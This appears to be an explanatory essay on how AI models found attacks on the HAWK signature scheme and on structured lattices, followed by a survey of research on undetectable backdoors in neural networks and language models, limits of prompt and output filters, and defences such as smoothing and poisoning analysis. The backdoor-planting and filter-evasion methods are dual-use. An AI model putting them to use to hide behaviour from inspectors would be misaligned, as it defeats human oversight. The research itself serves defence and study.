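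HAWK starts from a lattice made up of all points with whole-number coordinates. The signer picks skewed arrows that generate this lattice, publishes their lengths and the angles between them, and keeps the arrows secret. In two dimensions, suppose the arrows are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 5 and 2. Multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which, together with the lengths, determines the angle. An attacker who finds any arrows with whole-number coordinates that fit these three numbers can forge signatures.

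The lattice isomorphism problem is to find how one lattice can be turned to coincide with another. This is easy in two dimensions, because only a few short vectors need checking. HAWK-512 uses the same problem in 1,024 dimensions. Its designers took an easy object and disguised it, as Merkle and Hellman did in their knapsack scheme.

A symmetry of the grid can help an attacker see through the disguise. For example, swapping the two coordinates maps the grid onto itself. The swap leaves the arrow (1, 1) in place and sends (2, 1) to (1, 2), which is three times (1, 1) minus (2, 1). An attacker can check this rule without seeing any coordinates, because it leaves the published numbers 5, 2 and 3 unchanged. The attacker can then search separately among the points that the swap leaves in place and the points that it reverses. Each set lies on a line, so one search in two dimensions becomes two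 searches in one dimension.

van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that this works for the real scheme. Knowing one suitable symmetry, beyond trivial ones such as reversing every arrow, would at least halve the dimension of the problem and so halve the bits of security. They had no such symmetry and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK. Pulles (2025), in *Hawk*, presented the result at NIST's own conference that September.

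The argument that nobody could forge HAWK signatures depended on an assumption introduced for HAWK. There had been an earlier warning in 2024, when other researchers broke that assumption with a different symmetry. The designers then changed the assumption's definition so that using this symmetry no longer counted as breaking it. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, observed that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over time while the basis for its concrete hardness became "less clean". In its May 2026 report, NIST asked for more analysis of HAWK's lattice problem in the number system that the scheme used.

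### Sixty hours and $100,000

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, had found a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that attackers could use. HAWK stores its numbers as coefficients of polynomials, and replacing x with −x changes the sign of every odd-power coefficient. The model used this operation to construct the symmetry. An attacker can recover the symmetry from the public key by finding a shortest vector in another lattice of half the dimension, and can then apply van Gent and Pulles's method.

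Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can recover a HAWK-512 key by solving shortest-vector problems in 257 dimensions, whereas earlier attacks had to work in all 1,024 dimensions.

Anthropic had run several copies of the model together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and eventually persuaded the first. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours, and the model time cost roughly $100,000.

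The attack has run from start to finish only on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anthropic says that the work needed to recover a HAWK-256 key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that these two figures do not appear together in the technical paper's table, which gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸ under one way of estimating the work and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² under another. Depending on which pair is used, the attack reduces the work by a factor of between 4 million and 67 million.

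Anthropic posted figures on NIST's public forum for the two versions intended for use, and they match the paper's. The figures are numbers of logic gates, the elementary steps of a computation. The first row below shows NIST's estimates for the AES key search that each version had to match.

| Gates needed | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| To find the corresponding AES key | 2¹⁴³ | 2²⁷² |
| To recover a HAWK key, before the attack | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ |
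| After it, at most | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁸² |
| After it, by the HAWK designers' usual estimating method | about 2⁸¹ | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Only the last row matches the common description of the attack as halving HAWK's strength. At 10¹⁸ gates a second, 2¹⁰⁸ gates would take ten million years, but 2⁸¹ would take about a month. Gate counts of this kind usually leave out the work of storing and moving the huge lists that lattice attacks need. Anthropic considers the larger versions of HAWK still impractical to attack.

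The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the announcement. According to their website, Hawk, simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive. The table shows why. HAWK-1024 now barely meets the standard set for HAWK-512, with a 1,221-byte signature and a 2,440-byte public key. Falcon, a rival lattice scheme that NIST has already selected, is designed to meet the same standard with 666 and 897 bytes.

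Hengyi Luo posted a separate attack to the forum and said that GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance. The preprint was dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. The attack uses a different method and is weaker, since for HAWK-512 it still requires solving an approximate shortest-vector problem in 385 dimensions.

A more dramatic claim had already failed. In June, four researchers proposed an attack that would break HAWK in polynomial time if four plausible but unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with help from two AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at dimension 8 and in none of 51 at dimension 16. He traced the failure to one of the four assumptions, which implied that the number of attempts would grow only polynomially.

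### CryptanalysisBench

HAWK was only one target, and someone might have picked it because it was weak. CryptanalysisBench, released on 20 July, covers many more schemes. Researchers from Anthropic, ETH Zurich and three other universities assembled its 191 tasks, in which an AI model has to attack a cryptographic scheme. The Hacker News reports that the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier first tier. In the second tier, they broke between six and twelve schemes at full strength.

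Two of those results concern designs that other people had proposed for real use. Two Claude models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices, after two queries. Another model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a key-agreement scheme, and turned it into a working attack. Neither scheme became a standard, so specialists had less reason to keep studying them. Product makers also use many obscure or proprietary ciphers that have probably been studied even less.

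### Structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some versions of ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Two standards already in use rely on Module-LWE, ML-KEM and NIST's main lattice signature standard, ML-DSA.

The extra structure that keeps ML-KEM's keys small is a repeating pattern. Ordinary LWE uses a table of unrelated random numbers, so a 256-by-256 block contains 65,536 of them. In ML-KEM, each row of such a block is a shifted copy of the row above, with some signs changed, so 256 numbers determine the whole block. This is one reason the smallest version of ML-KEM has a public key of 800 bytes, while FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, needs 9,616. The pattern also creates symmetries for an attacker to exploit.

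The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Such an algorithm can be a major advance and still be useless at present. Suppose, for example, that the best known attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| n | Known attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²¹⁹⁷ |
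| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

The new attack is far too slow to be practical at the size in use, and it becomes faster than the known attack only at sizes where both are far from feasible. Larger keys would also help much less against the new attack than against the known one, as with the hypothetical n¹⁰ factoring method. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 adds 2,048 bits of security against the known attack but only 547 against the new one.

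The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel of 21 researchers mentioned earlier, reached a similar verdict on the real algorithm. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the algorithm needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The group expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum schemes, because much smaller quantum computers would be enough to break the older systems. It also urged NIST to standardise more schemes of different designs, even if they are less efficient.

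Press reports disagreed about what the attack requires. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that it needs a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), citing CyberScoop, attributed to the review group an estimate that the number of operations has at least 302 digits. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has exactly 302 digits, both reports are probably based on the same number. The group's statement compares attacks by the computation they require, so the number most likely counts operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) gives a figure of billions of reliable qubits, which is also compatible with this reading, because a machine of that size could perform 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations if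 it ran for long enough.

According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

### How the news came out

Anthropic gave the findings to several members of the future review group on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and rumours spread in the meantime. On 29 November Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a link to the group's new website without explanation, which many people took as a sign of a disaster. He then said that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement.

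The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been shown Anthropic's paper, posted a scrambled form, or hash, of its title. By the next morning someone had reversed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. People can guess a paper's title, unlike a random input, and check each guess by hashing it.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, complained that a "nothingburger" had frightened people. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) put part of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the papers.

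Anthropic had good reason to consult specialists before publishing, since it could not be sure on its own that deployed systems were safe. But once the reviewers concluded that those systems were safe, further silence protected nobody. Anthropic could have answered the main question without revealing the method by briefly stating that the result did not affect any system in use. HAWK's designers had also received a private warning, about a month before publication, and no comparable panic followed.

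### Did the process work?

Anthropic called the HAWK attack an example of "cryptography research working as intended". Researchers found the weakness before any product depended on the scheme and published code that others could run, and estimates of the computation needed for the attack showed how much strength HAWK had lost. Its designers withdrew it within a day, and NIST had eight other signature schemes to consider. SIKE failed more completely, but also before NIST had standardised it.

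Less reassuringly, these breaks also show that years of expert review can miss a much better attack. In early 2026 a careful engineer could have said accurately that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and that the best known attack on HAWK-512 took 2¹⁵⁰ gates. Yet an attack taking at most 2¹⁰⁸ was already available to anyone who put the right ideas together. When SIKE was broken, its basic design had been public for eleven years, and Kani's theorem, which the attack used, had been public for twenty-five.

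In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction. Van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. This makes the AI's contribution look smaller, but it also makes the two years of review look weaker, because the final step was apparently within reach and nobody published it for about a year after van Gent and Pulles had described what was needed.

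Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, says the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key encryption, even those as old as RSA's, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. On this view, two years of review is weak evidence that a scheme is secure unless we also know how many capable people tried to break it.

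The kind of attack also matters. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, noted that researchers had spent decades trying to break lattice systems with classical computers but had worked much less on quantum attacks. The November algorithm is quantum, and the review group reports that Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme.

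As attacks become easier to attempt, a scheme's survival may eventually be better evidence of its security. The review group considers the November work meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, partly because Anthropic found no better attack on them. A failed search doesn't prove that no such attack exists, but this one is more informative than a failure by someone who never finds anything, because the same project found a new attack on structured lattices. How much more informative depends on the effort Anthropic put into each. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* argues that AI laboratories will need to share what they tried, what they could not break and how hard they worked on it.

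### Young assumptions and old ones

The damage was much worse for assumptions that served one scheme than for those that many schemes share.

| Assumption | Introduced | Main schemes that use it | Effect of the new attack at intended sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isogenies with published points | 2011 | SIKE and close relatives | keys recovered within hours |
| Lattice isomorphism in HAWK's number system | 2022 | HAWK | 2¹⁵⁰ gates reduced to 2¹⁰⁸ or fewer |
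| Ring-LWE and Module-LWE | around 2010 | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and many others | none |
| Plain LWE | 2005 | FrodoKEM and others | no new attack |

Age explains only part of this, since SIKE's assumption was nearly as old as ring-LWE. Ring-LWE was also independent of any one scheme, as Goldwasser and Kalai ask, so many more researchers had reason to attack it. The extra points that SIKE needed to work and the number system that HAWK's designers chose for speed both gave attackers something that the general problem would not have. Two years of review is weak evidence for such assumptions. Plain LWE and AES have a much longer record of attacks by many more people, and the July announcement added to it, since Anthropic's model could speed up attacks only on a shortened version of AES.

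A long record of surviving attacks can be weaker evidence of security than it looks. Robert McEliece proposed encryption based on error-correcting codes in 1978, and its modern version, Classic McEliece, is considered a conservative choice. Saarinen lists five new lines of attack on McEliece-type schemes in 2026. Most would take more than 2²⁵⁶ operations against Classic McEliece, and he found no convincing evidence for or against the most ambitious one. His AI-assisted attack solved a McEliece challenge in about six minutes on a laptop, but the challenge used unusual parameters that Classic McEliece does not use.

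There may also be unpublished attacks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to thezvi, these were unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. The next day Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Cryptographers have studied the general problem behind such curves since 1985. Until the findings are public, outsiders cannot tell how far that study justified trusting the curves, or how much computation an attack would take.

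### Designing for replacement

When an old assumption weakens without warning, the damage depends on how quickly its users can switch to another. Engineers call this ability crypto-agility. A web browser and a server, for instance, agree at the start of each connection which algorithms to use, so their makers can add a new one through a software update. A device with a single signature scheme built into its hardware may be impossible to change.

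Most organisations are slow to replace weakened cryptography. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* estimates that most would need years to change a cryptographic setting everywhere they use it, and that some hardware will never allow the change. One reason, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, is that applications and devices often come with their own cryptography, so each needs a separate update. Many organisations would first have to find out where they use cryptography. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, and until the end of 2031 to move them to post-quantum signatures.

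A replacement must also be available. NIST chose HQC in March 2025, but planned to take about two years to complete the standard. That delay is a practical reason to follow the review group's advice to standardise varied designs early, even inefficient ones. FrodoKEM's public keys are twelve times as large as ML-KEM's, but a network that can already handle them has an alternative if someone finds a practical attack on structured lattices.

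Supporting several algorithms is also risky, because an attacker may be able to steer a connection towards the weakest. In 2015 researchers showed that they could make many web servers use 512-bit RSA keys, even though the servers also supported much stronger ones. The weak keys were left over from American export rules of the 1990s, and the servers' operators had never disabled them.

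## When does hardness protect the attacker?

A hardness assumption protects whoever holds the secret. In encryption, the defender holds the key and the attacker has to search for it. But an attacker can also hide something and leave the defender to search for it, and the same assumptions then guarantee that the defender's inspection will fail.

In "Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" (2010), Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge showed how computational hardness can protect a dishonest bank. The bank bundles pools of loans into products, each of which pays out unless too many of its pools go bad. The bank knows which pools are bad, and the buyers do not. Spread evenly, the bad pools do little harm to any one product. If the bank instead concentrates them in a few products, those products fail far more often, but the full list of which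 pools are in which products still looks random. To catch the bank, buyers would have to find a group of products that contain too many of the same pools. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this when the list is large, although a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possibility.

Cryptographers suspect that computational hardness protected a backdoor in one of their own standards. In 2006 NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. A year later Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number connecting them and could use it to predict the generator's output. Anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find that number. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the US National Security Agency had planted the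 weakness, and NIST dropped the generator. Studying the points could not have shown whether the weakness was planted, because honestly chosen points look the same.

### A loan classifier trained by someone else

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a company training a machine learning model for a client could have the same advantage over that client. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications it kept back. But the company may have built in a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few details of the application, and it could sell this service to applicants.

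The definition compares two ways of training. An honest company runs an algorithm called Train on the bank's data, while a dishonest one runs Backdoor, which produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can use a third algorithm, Activate, to change an application slightly so that it gets the opposite answer. The distance between the original and changed applications, on some agreed measure, stays below a fixed limit.

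The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. A tester is any polynomial-time algorithm that examines a classifier and outputs "clean" or "suspicious". It may label some of Train's classifiers suspicious, but it must label Backdoor's classifiers suspicious at almost the same rate. The difference between the two rates must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows.

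The guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, like a customer who rents access to a model. Under white-box undetectability, the tester also has the complete description of the model, including every weight.

With either version, accuracy tests can't detect the backdoor. If Train's classifiers are right 95% of the time, Backdoor's must be too, since a tester could otherwise tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be very rare in ordinary data.

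### The assumption behind each theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in three settings.

| What the attacker can backdoor | What the tester may see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Networks trained with random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case |
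| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and the training data | It is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points, in a random network |

Hiding the backdoor from a tester who can only query the classifier requires only that one-way functions exist, which is as weak as cryptographic assumptions get. One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, and the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature made with the attacker's key. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. If a random input contains a valid signature with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a bank that tests a billion random inputs a second for a century has about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding one.

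The theorem covers every classifier, but only if the input has room for a signature. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 512 bits, and one from the lattice scheme Falcon takes 5,328. A photograph with a million pixels contains three million colour values, and nobody would notice a change to the last bit of 512 of them. A loan application with a name, age, income, address and amount has much less room, so the bank in the example may be safer than the theorem suggests.

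This backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. An applicant who buys one altered application from the company cannot use it to produce others. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the network, so a careful tester who can read the weights might recognise it. That tester still could not trigger the backdoor.

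A dishonest trainer can deceive a tester who can read everything by using a network in which some weights are random. In the random Fourier features method, the network has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random from a bell curve and never adjusts. Only the output layer learns from the data. The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm on the client's own data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution.

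Suppose a tester sees the weight pairs (0.7, −0.02), (−0.4, 0.44) and (1.3, −0.18), which look random. Three times the first number plus five times the second gives 2, 1 and 3, and untampered weights would give whole numbers only by accident. The multipliers 3 and 5 are the attacker's secret. The real problem has hundreds of multipliers, and the totals are only close to whole numbers. Deciding whether such multipliers exist is called continuous LWE, a problem related to learning with errors (LWE). Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is as hard as approximate lattice problems on every lattice.

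If those lattice problems are hard, no efficient tester can detect the tampering, even after the trainer hands over the random numbers. But this backdoor is easy to copy because the attacker makes the same change to every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and add the difference to other inputs.

The theorem is asymptotic, like the one behind ML-KEM that Bernstein criticised, and its guarantee may not apply to networks of ordinary size. Under the theorem, the attacker can change as few as d^ε of an input's d numbers, where ε can be any fixed positive number. But the guarantee depends on a lattice problem with only as many dimensions as there are changed numbers. If an input has 10,000 numbers and ε = 1/4, the lattice problem has ten dimensions, so it is trivial to solve and the proof guarantees nothing. For a problem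 in 1,000 dimensions with ε = 1/2, each input would need a million numbers.

The attacker relies on the hardness of lattice problems here, so a better lattice algorithm would help the inspector. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not obviously help, because it exploits the structure of special lattices and this theorem relies on general ones.

### Why inspection cannot certify robustness

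A classifier is robust if small changes to an input never change its answer. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that fools the classifier, and ordinary classifiers have many of them. Suppose someone invents a training algorithm that always produces robust classifiers, and an inspector wants a test to certify that they are robust.

If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from robust ones, even though every input has a nearby adversarial example. If the inspector's test passes 99% of the robust classifiers, it must also pass almost exactly 99% of the backdoored ones, none of which is robust. Otherwise, the test would detect the backdoor.

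Improving the training algorithm does not necessarily help. The theorem on random Fourier features holds for any method of training the output layer, including methods designed to make it provably robust.

The white-box theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. Most modern networks start with random weights, but training then adjusts all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive this. Any case against certifying a large modern network by reading its weights therefore has to rest on other results. The argument also assumes that the inspector only examines the finished classifier and does not supervise training or modify the classifier before use.

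Signatures can also protect the defender in this setting. Sanjam Garg and colleagues showed in 2020 that for some learning tasks, a classifier can check signatures contained in its inputs. Adversarial examples still exist, but no efficient attacker can find them.

### Obfuscated models

"Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models" (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box backdoors to a wider class of neural networks and to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that, given two programs of the same size that compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. This can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

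*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies two drawbacks of using obfuscation to hide a backdoor. Known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient to use in practice, and honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits, because otherwise the obfuscation would give the attacker away. A client who expected an ordinary network and received an obfuscated one would have reason to refuse it even without detecting a backdoor.

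Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They aimed to create a backdoor that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights.

### When unlimited computation does not help

All these attackers rely on the tester having limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues drop that assumption. Their honest and backdoored networks come from almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

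The simplest version of the problem is close to PARTITION. The network's first layer multiplies the inputs by a list of random numbers, and the secret is a way to split that list into two groups with nearly equal totals. A trainer who picks the split before the numbers knows the secret, but a user who receives only the numbers has to find it. The best known efficient method is still Karmarkar and Karp's differencing method. For a list of 1,000 numbers, it gets the totals to within about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of each other, ignoring constants, while splits as close as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ exist.

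With unlimited computation, the user could find one of those splits by trying every possible split. But finding one would prove nothing, because honest lists contain such splits too.

This backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one to which the network gives almost the same output, rather than flip the network's answer. If a system recognises images by comparing outputs, the trainer could use the backdoor to make it accept a false match. When Bogdanov and colleagues tried it on small pictures of ankle boots, the network's output for an altered boot was much closer to its output for the original than to its output for another boot.

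The attacker changes every number in the input by exactly one unit, so the harm depends on the data. In a photograph with 256 levels of brightness, a change of one level is barely visible, and it is not an error for a network to give both versions the same output. If each number can take only a few values, the altered input may be very different from the original.

The theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

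- The first layer compresses the input using random weights that stay fixed during training.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

If standard lattice problems are hard, the attacker's matches are closer than any a user can efficiently find. The factor by which they are closer grows roughly as 2^(n/m), where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the number of outputs. Computational hardness therefore keeps others from using the backdoor rather than from detecting it.

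A tester can still do slightly better than guessing, because the planted weights are slightly smaller on average than honest ones. The tester can measure this by adding up the squares of the weights. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, planting lowers the sum by about 7% of a standard deviation. A tester who judges one network by this sum would be right about 51% of the time, instead of 50%. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test can beat this kind of advantage by more than a logarithmic factor, however much computation it uses.

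Even this advantage is large by cryptographic standards, under which an advantage should shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n. It could help an auditor who has many networks from the same trainer, but it is almost no help to a client with one. At a hundredfold compression, about 1,800 independently backdoored networks would be enough to make the total shortfall three times its random variation.

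Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness, pointed out by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, in Goldwasser and colleagues' earlier backdoor for random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needed much smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples do, but someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that are better than the key holder's. The tampering remains undetectable, but the key gives the attacker no power that others lack.

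### Filters outside a model

A company that cannot inspect a language model may still try to filter its prompts and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering prompts cannot work for every model if the filter runs much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open, an amount the model can perform but the filter cannot.

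Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that check the model's answers. It applies even to filters that run for longer than the model, but it relies on a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access directly. The researchers acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, so the theorems don't show how well a filter works on any particular model in use.

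### Checking the training instead of the model

Clients can avoid some of these backdoors by controlling how the trainer works. The white-box attacks of Goldwasser and colleagues tamper only with the trainer's random numbers, so the client can prevent them by supplying those numbers. Alternatively, several parties can each commit to a secret number and then combine them, which gives a random result as long as at least one party is honest.

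The trainer must also prove that they used those numbers and ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Cryptographers know how to construct such proofs, but producing one takes much more work than the training itself. The client must also know which algorithm to ask for. A bank that hires a company for its expertise cannot specify the algorithm, and Goldwasser and colleagues left that case open.

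Training the finished model a little more may not disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

### Removal without detection

A defender can also weaken a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such method, smoothing, in which the client runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. Suppose the outputs range from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then the smoothed outputs for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most about 3.84r/σ, whatever the attacker did to the model.

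More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and the provable trade-off can be poor. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which smoothing may triple a model's average error, say from 0.05 to 0.15, but guarantees that the answer moves by no more than 0.25 when the inputs change slightly. By their formula, a model with yes-or-no inputs would need about nine billion of them before that guarantee covered a change to one input.

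Smoothing may work better than the proof guarantees. Experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2019 suggested that several ordinary networks remain accurate after smoothing. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan went further in "Oblivious Defense in ML Models" (2025), showing that a defender can provably remove backdoors without looking inside the model if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern. The idea resembles the trick for discrete logarithms, which turns any instance into a random one.

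Suppose the correct answer is three times the first input plus twice the second, but the defender doesn't know this formula and has only a model that is right on nearly all inputs. For the input (4, 1) the answer should be 14, but the attacker has rigged the model to output 50. The defender picks a random input, (7, 3), and adds it to the suspicious one, giving (11, 4). The model returns 41 for (11, 4) and 27 for (7, 3), and the difference is 14, the correct answer. Each of these two inputs looks random on its own, so the attacker is unlikely to have rigged either. The defender can repeat this with other random inputs and take the most common result.

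This works because the correct answers follow a linear formula, and the 2025 paper extends the approach to polynomials and some other patterns. The defender has to assume that the correct answers follow such a pattern, but only has to assume that the model is mostly accurate. Nobody knows a comparable formula for whether a photograph shows a cat or whether a paragraph is good advice.

### Functions simple enough to learn

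Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu asked in "Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" (2025) which kinds of model a defender can protect. In their game, the attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one input, the trigger, and the same answer almost everywhere else. The defender only has to say whether the input it has just received is the trigger, not whether the function is backdoored. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

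If the functions are efficiently learnable from examples, the defender can win. The defender runs the suspect model on many random inputs and trains a fresh model on the outputs. Those inputs will almost certainly not include the trigger, so the fresh model learns only the normal behaviour. When a new input arrives, the defender runs both models on it and raises an alarm if their outputs differ.

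Some functions are easier to defend than to learn, and the paper gives decision trees as an example. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all functions that circuits of polynomial size can compute. The result assumes an attacker who can choose any function in this very broad class. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control.

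### Backdoors that enter through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines poisoning attacks, in which the attacker adds examples with chosen labels or responses to the training data and relies on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Most published backdoor attacks on language models work this way. Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and asks whether an attacker can install a verifier that defenders cannot reconstruct.

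The central lemma applies when the attacker labels a sample of inputs as triggers or non-triggers and trains a model on it. If the model reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs, it has learned the verifier from labelled examples. The training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for the verifier, and a defender with an equally large labelled sample can run it too.

The lemma also bounds the error. If half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires by mistake on 2% of other inputs, it misclassifies 6% of all inputs. The defender's reconstruction will typically be equally accurate. If no efficient algorithm can learn a verifier, training cannot install it either.

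A secret key does not change this. A defender who sees the input can read any key it contains, and a key that isn't in the input can reach the model only through the labels, so the lemma applies. The lemma does not cover signature backdoors or tampered random numbers, because their attackers write to the model directly or control the randomness.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with a fixed phrase. The defender trained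 another copy of the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers, using a sample of the same size.

The table gives the range across the four models when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker, training lists | Attacker, new lists | Defender, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

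The attacker and the defender succeeded together or failed together. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of the training lists but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Sixteen weights are far too few to test cryptographic hardness, but Kaneko explains that at this size the rule is hard for the usual way of training neural networks, which an attacker who poisons data depends on.

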